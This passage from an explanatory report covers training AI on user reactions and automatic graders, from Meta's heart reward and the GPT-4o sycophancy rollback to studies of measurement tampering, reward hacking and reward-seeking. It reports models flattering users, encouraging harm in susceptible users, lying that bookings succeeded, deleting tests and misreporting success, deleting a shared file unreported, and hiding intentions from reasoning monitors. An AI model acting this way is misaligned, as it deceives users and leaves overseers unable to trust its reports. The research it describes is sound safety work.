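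To catch subtler fakes, Wei and Li's detector learns to tell real videos from slightly damaged copies of them. A program makes the copies by shifting the face by two frames for part of a video, shifting the sound by 0.02 to 0.05 seconds, or replacing a single frame and its sound with a similar moment from nearby. The detector's AUC was 77.8% on TalkingHeadBench. On trimmed AV-Deepfake1M, it was 89.2%, compared with 83.5% for AVH-Align.

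This brings back labels, although a program supplies them, and also the risk that the detector will learn traces of the editing program. Wei and Li reduced this risk by smoothing the edges of each change and choosing similar frames. The detector's scores on four datasets show that it learned more than the traces of one program, but they don't show which cues it used.

### Datasets built to exclude the silence

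Some newer datasets try to remove such differences before anyone trains a detector. In *MOZAIC*, Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026) gave real and fake clips the same opening silence, volume and file format. Simple classifiers that used only file, frame and sound statistics scored at most 57%, close to chance. Generated voices often carry traces of the vocoder, the program that produces the final sound wave, so the researchers also passed the real voices through one.

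The fake voices in this dataset keep the words and timing of the original speech and change only who seems to be speaking, so an alignment detector would have little misalignment to find. Audio-visual chatbots also struggled. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified 43.6% of the clips in which only the picture was fake, but 7.5% of those in which only the voice was. Detectors trained on the labelled clips identified which part was fake with up to 98.4% accuracy, but the best of them fell to 78.3% when trained without clips from the face-swapping program.

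*AV-FABLE* (Huang, Au and colleagues, 2026) pairs every altered video with a real counterpart that went through the same cutting, joining and exporting. A classifier that used only the files' technical details scored at most 54.6%. The dataset covers more than people talking, and includes changes such as an added sound that suggests an event that never happened. Huang and colleagues consider it insufficient to check whether sound and picture are consistent, because an added sound can fit the picture perfectly well.

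Using matched twins doesn't remove the traces that a generator leaves inside the altered part, so a detector may learn those traces instead of something common to all fakes. Whether this matters depends on how the detector is used, because the traces are good evidence until forgers switch to another generator.

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, write that detectors with good benchmark scores routinely fail on videos found online. On videos that circulated online in 2024, the best simple classifier in Boldisor and colleagues' tests scored 76.0% after training on AV-Deepfake1M's labels, and SpeechForensics, which had learned only from real videos, scored 75.6%. The test had only 70 real clips, so this difference is too small to favour either approach. Training on labelled examples from the same online collection did no better, with a best score of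 75.5%, so these videos also seem harder to judge.

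## Training assistants on users' reactions

The deepfake detectors, like all the models described so far, learned from recordings that existed before training began. An AI assistant can also learn from a natural signal, its users' reactions, but those reactions depend on what the assistant writes. Training can therefore improve the reactions without improving the answers.

Every use of an assistant produces such signals at no extra cost. Some users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Others give feedback without meaning to, for example by deleting a suggested line of code or rephrasing a question. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages repeated an earlier request with added feedback, such as a correction.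 Only 1.25% expressed praise.

### From a keypress to a reward

The simplest example comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs over 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

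0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if p is above 25%. Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data within about two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer that they didn't want.

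Reactions to chat assistants are much rarer. Users of Meta's chatbot mark only about one response in a thousand with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a response is to receive a heart. It learned from a million responses, 100,000 of them with hearts, and could then score responses no user had seen. During reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote four responses to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score.

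Companies usually train reward models on the judgements of paid raters, who compare responses using written guidelines. Paid raters also make mistakes, but the company chooses what they judge and can tell them to check accuracy or safety. Users choose when and why to react. In Meta's data, hearts were concentrated in areas such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. The reward model trained on them was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues combined it with two reward models trained on paid raters' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

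### Hearts and goodbyes

To measure the effect of the hearts, the Meta researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Real users then tried each version on about a million prompts.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
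|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even with a million prompts, the smaller gain has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 1% to 19%.

The last column shows a shortcut. The version with the highest weight overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and in one conversation it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people often give one as they leave. The reward model learned this association from existing conversations, much as the perception models learned theirs, and reinforcement learning then made the assistant say goodbye more often. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

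An assistant can add goodbyes, flattery or agreement to its answers, and any of these may change how the user reacts. A picture network that relies on a microphone's hum has no similar influence over its training data, because it can't add the hum to a recording.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. Even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. Whether this tone is an improvement depends on what the training is meant to achieve. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where some people may want a friendlier companion.

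The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But those versions had not been trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score remains reliable once an assistant is trained to raise it. The researchers limited the goodbyes by lowering the weight. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but left this for later work.

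### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, and its account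 describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

Research on people's ratings makes the explanation plausible. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones.

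The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard question sets, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and so released the update.

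The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly overlapped with the training signal. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on it. The testers' impressions were the only check in OpenAI's account that pointed to the problem.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to the release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results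 look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI still considers users' clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Conversations with Anthropic's Claude show why short-term feedback can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a software search for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe case, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

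Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent can't reflect that regret. Later feedback would not always help either, because most users who had come to believe conspiracy theories during their conversations still held those beliefs when they described acting on them.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

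Thumbs-up clicks can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and repeated the process. They created four situations:

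- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model reported it.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful had a good experience if they did, and then rated the model more highly.
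- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use and violence, lied that bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

Most real people in a therapy conversation would probably not reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

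A model can get more reward by targeting susceptible users, even when they are rare. Suppose that ordinary users give 1 for sound advice and −1 for harmful encouragement, and that susceptible users do the opposite. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that always gives sound advice has an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users averages 1. The difference is small, but once the model gives ordinary users sound advice, it can gain more only by giving susceptible users harmful encouragement.

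The model could distinguish the groups by the background information it received about each user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed this hint and the groups differed in other ways. Paid raters are harder to target than users, who often reveal a lot about themselves. A model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

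This kind of targeting can go undetected in average scores. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell. But the model's scores on the safety tests improved, so the remedy made the problem harder to detect.

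The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, another language model, review the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely saying that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided the bad rating for a failed booking and was harder for the filter to detect.

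These experiments show what training can do if susceptible users exist, but not how common such users are or how often real assistants target them. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected problems. They describe the feedback about trying something harmful, used in one of these situations, as unrealistic. The model responded only once or twice in each conversation. The researchers did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They found similar behaviour after training Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

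### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, on users' live reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version before releasing it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster.

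The training also produced two unwanted behaviours. One was that Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so making one let the model avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

The second behaviour was asking unnecessary questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. So it learned to respond to risky tasks with a clarifying question instead of an edit, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring data and changed the reward. A reward of 0 for showing nothing is useful in the Tab model because the best choice is often to make no suggestion, but a user who asks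 Composer to change code usually needs an edit.

Both behaviours took advantage of how Cursor had converted users' reactions into rewards. They did not involve pleasing the user, so a more honest or discerning user would not have prevented them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training, because people who are trying to get work done will notice them, whereas a simulated test might just record a higher score. This argument is stronger for code than for personal advice. Programmers often find out quickly whether code works, but someone who receives flattering or misleading advice may never realize it.

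### Gains from follow-up messages

A follow-up message can reveal what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down can't. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages without first turning them into ratings. Suppose that someone asks a model to answer only "YES" or "NO", receives "YES, water is wet", and complains. The method adds the complaint to the original question and measures how this changes the probability of each token, or piece of text, in the answer the model already gave:

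training signal for a token = log [ P(token, given the question and complaint) / P(token, given the question) ]

If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and training makes the word less likely in such answers. An unrelated follow-up, such as a new arithmetic question, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

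The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, first with conversations selected because they contained feedback and then with random ones.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
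| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

When the conversations contain feedback, the gains are modest but appear on every test. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on general chat but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. The users in these conversations were responding to older OpenAI models, so the model in training could not influence their reactions. That removes the danger seen with the hearts and the GPT-4o update, but the results therefore don't show how the method would behave in a live product.

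Jin and colleagues obtained larger gains from WildChat by having a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers according to the user's feedback, then training it to prefer the rewritten version. Ten people each compared 50 responses, and they preferred the trained model to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 72.6% of the time. A second method, which used a reward model to choose between answers based on a summary of the user's earlier conversations, reached 74.0%.

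Much of the benefit depended on a filter that used reward models to remove poor examples. On an automatic test that simulates users' judgements, the rewriting method gained 23.4 points with the filter and only 2.5 without it. The same method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in that case the feedback came from simulated users who pointed out errors that human annotators had already marked.

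The content of a complaint can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without access to the complaint, and trained smaller models on these answers. With WildChat data, access to the complaints raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, its score fell from 28.0 to 23.4, possibly because training a model to guess what users left unstated makes it worse at following detailed instructions.

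Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests, so simply rewarding praised answers could weaken a model's safety training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested their method live, training a model as it interacted with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Someone could use the same flexibility to steer a model towards harmful behaviour, because the method doesn't distinguish well-meant from malicious feedback.

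## Sensors and automatic graders as judges of an agent's work

Cursor had to wait for programmers to react before it could reward Composer, but for many tasks a program can judge the result within seconds. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, changes something on a computer or in the physical world. A camera or other sensor, a test suite, or another model then reports whether the agent succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that report as the reward. Developers can therefore train on far more attempts than people could inspect. But the report is a proxy for the outcome, so it can indicate success when the agent has failed.

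*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and two tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and that 2 + 2 gives 4. A function that only doubles the first number passes both tests but returns 2 for 1 + 3.

Images can mislead in a similar way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the campaign group MIRI, describes an early experiment in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. It learned instead to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the person judging it. An automatic check of the same image could make the same mistake.

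### Exact checks and approximate ones

Some checks measure the outcome itself. The rules of a game, for example, determine who won. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so unless it has a bug, a model can earn the reward only by proving the statement it was given. The main remaining risk is that someone has formalised the wrong statement.

Most tasks have no such check, but approximate graders still have advantages over people. A test suite normally gives the same code the same result every time, and running it again takes very little effort. Unlike a user's rating, its result also can't be raised by flattery.

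Another model can judge qualities that are hard to write tests for and can also look for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems where cheating was easy, then compared a language model judge with extra tests the agents had not seen, checking both against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little.

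However, a model used as a grader has its own biases. According to Rogero, a reward model that OpenAI built to give its AI a "nerdy" personality scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models. Several versions of ChatGPT ended up seeming obsessed with goblins. As with the goodbyes in Meta's chatbot, the grader had rewarded an incidental detail.

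### Is the diamond still in the vault?

An agent can also manipulate several measurements so that they indicate success when it hasn't achieved the outcome, which Roger and colleagues call measurement tampering. In 2023 they built four text datasets to test whether a detector could recognise it. They wrote or generated the discrepancies between measurements and outcomes themselves instead of training an agent to tamper.

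| Dataset | What the detector must determine | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a simulated vault still contain its diamond after a short program has run? | The greatest shine and hardness in the vault, and whether its printed contents include a diamond |
| Generated stories | Does an AI in a story really reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions |
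| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition, which should trigger three changes to it? | Whether the changed text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference |
| Function correctness | Is a piece of code correct? | The results of five to ten tests |

GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true answers for the stories, so that dataset measures agreement with GPT-4's version of events rather than with real bank accounts.

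Each dataset has a trusted part, with examples simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. In the larger untrusted part, some measurements are misleading, and the detector gets no ground-truth labels during training. The test uses only examples where every measurement indicates a good outcome, although the actual outcome is bad in some of them. The score is the AUC for telling the real successes from the false ones.

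This is difficult because a model trained on the measurements can learn to predict them instead of the outcome. In the vault, it would learn to predict whether the readings indicate a diamond. This fits the training data perfectly but cannot distinguish between the test cases, because the readings indicate a diamond in all of them.

One of the best methods relied on having several measurements of each example. If a program swaps the diamond for an equally hard but dull rock, the hardness reading stays good while the shine reading turns bad. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal representation to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. They hoped it would learn signs of tampering that were also present when every measurement was falsely good.

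They compared their methods with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted examples, and with a detector trained on the true answers, which showed what was achievable:

- On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the baselines. The paper's discussion puts all four well below the achievable score, although its summary describes them as close to it.
- On the stories, the method based on conflicting measurements did best but was far from perfect, while the detector trained on true answers was almost perfect.
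- The same method clearly beat the baselines on text properties, but a gap remained.
- On function correctness, the baselines did better than the new methods, and nothing closed the large gap to the achievable score.

The last result is weak evidence about detecting tampering in general. The model used there predicted the test results poorly, with an AUC of 0.77 for individual tests, compared with 0.97 for the vault's measurements. All the models were also small by current standards, with at most seven billion parameters.

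### Agents that cheat in practice

By 2026, researchers no longer had to construct such discrepancies by hand, because agents were producing them. The usual term is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Rogero's review collects several cases:

- The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming test.
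- Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. It judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
- In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test they had been assigned.

Agents also cheat in ordinary work, but less often. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

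It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. Training on a flawed grader does not always produce cheating. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit flaws that researchers planted in four games. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that cheating was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems. EleutherAI's researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another.

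### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models on the same tasks and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

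| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This definition is broader than measurement tampering. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A gauge of free space would have been accurate but not shown the harm, because it measures only part of what the user wanted.

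The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but those between neighbouring models could be. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A low rate of cheating may not carry over to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 test by Kunvar Thaman, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman attributes this to training that suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

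### Closing loopholes

In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so the changes had not just made the tasks harder.

Instructions seem much less reliable. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test in which METR added different requests to a task. The model cheated 80% of the time both with the original prompt and when the prompt also asked it not to cheat. A request to use only methods the designer had probably intended raised the rate to 95%.

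An automatic reviewer can reject a cheat without stopping other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected, but only 34% did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

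The effect also carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A grader that catches every cheat would therefore keep bad work from being accepted, but it would not undo the influence of the examples.

Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many models write out. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification. But the monitor becomes another proxy if its verdict counts towards the reward. Rogero cites research in which models trained this way learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

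### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model can receive high rewards because it does what its developers want, or because it has learned to predict what the grader wants. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two look the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second pattern reward-seeking. They tested for it by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and measuring whether its behaviour followed:

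1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite. In a second set, the preferences were reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate.
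3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

For a behaviour A and its opposite B, the measure is

gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and the users prefer B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and the users prefer A)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over those of the other parties. The parties' preferences must conflict because, in preliminary tests that changed only one party's preferences, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so the result did not show whose preferences the models were following.

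The researchers tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

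| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was therefore honest when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, and mostly dishonest when it had learned the reverse. Both sets of documents greatly lowered the earlier version's rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. This affects the individual rates more than the gap between them, since both copies read similar documents.

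A broader test used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during the training run. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership. This suggests that training had made o3 more sensitive to the grader's preferences specifically, rather than to every preference it read about. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests similarly raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

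These results concern particular tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how often a released model behaves this way. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by the blogger vigji (2026), tried to replicate it in the open model Olmo 3. The project compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and did not find the effect. This is evidence that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result.

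### How a trait spreads during training

A trait can become more common in training even if the grader never checks for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures the trait in each answer, w is the answer's reward and w̄ is the average reward. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to get higher rewards. This form assumes that each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward and does not otherwise change them.

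Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. These receive an average reward of 0.8 and the others receive 0.6, so the overall average is 0.64. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.032, and dividing by 0.64 gives 0.05. The share of answers that involve this reasoning rises from 20% to 25% in one round. If the rewards stay the same, it passes 50% after five rounds.

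*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on a small artificial model in which a trait was linked to the quality of an action but did not appear in the reward. The trait spread when the link was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait.

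One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This could happen because variety reduces how often a narrow habit is rewarded. If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can earn rewards in 1,000 attempts. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, the same habit can earn rewards in only 10. A strategy that works everywhere can earn rewards in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at first, and the variety required grows roughly as a power of how unlikely it was.

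More varied data usually stopped the perception models from relying on shortcuts. X-rays from more hospitals or images from cameras at more heights make a shortcut fail in some of the training data. Predicting the grader, by contrast, can earn a reward in every environment that has a grader, so adding environments doesn't expose this shortcut.

Doing what the user asked works across environments, as reward-seeking does, so variety alone does not favor either strategy. Under the Price equation, selection favors whichever gets more reward. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over honest work each time a grader mistakenly rewards bad work. If every grader were exact, it would have no advantage, except perhaps in requiring less effort.

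## Checking a cheap signal against human judgement

Most graders are not exact, so developers need to know how often theirs rewards bad work. The grader's own scores can't tell them. They can check a grader, or any other proxy, in five ways, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Give a simple baseline only the suspected cue, as with the silence rule for deepfakes. If the baseline scores well, a model's high score on the same data is weak evidence that it has learned the target. But this doesn't show that the model uses the cue, and a cue that is useless alone may still help in combination with others.
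2. Run an intervention test, as with the cars pasted into road scenes. This shows whether the model uses the cue, but it can miss one that has a substitute, such as the metal token that helped to identify an X-ray's hospital.
3. Compare accuracy across subgroups and sources. This can expose a problem before anyone has identified the cue, but it requires correct answers and a record of where each example came from. It finds nothing if the shortcut works equally well in every group, and small groups give unreliable results.
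4. Use an explanation method, such as BiLRP, to find which parts of the input influenced the output. Nobody has to suspect a cue beforehand, but someone has to recognise it in the explanation.
5. Ask people to judge a random sample. This measures how often the proxy is wrong, whatever the reason. It can miss rare failures, mistakes that people overlook, and shortcuts that still work on the current data.

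Some automatic methods of finding shortcuts have the same weakness as comparing subgroups. According to the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, they may assume that the data includes a small group of examples without the cue. If every cow in a collection stands on grass, there is no such group.

Explanation methods have done badly when the person using them doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted cues and then tested three types of explanation: highlighting parts of the input, measuring the influence of a concept, and ranking training examples by their influence. All three were ineffective at detecting unknown cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The highlighting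 methods also raised false alarms about models that did not use the planted cue. BiLRP's success with X-rays, by contrast, involved printed text, which anyone can recognise.

### Combining the grader's verdicts with a human sample

Suppose that a grader passes 90% of 100,000 outputs, and that people then judge a random 400 of them:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 296 | 64 | 360 |
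| Grader fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

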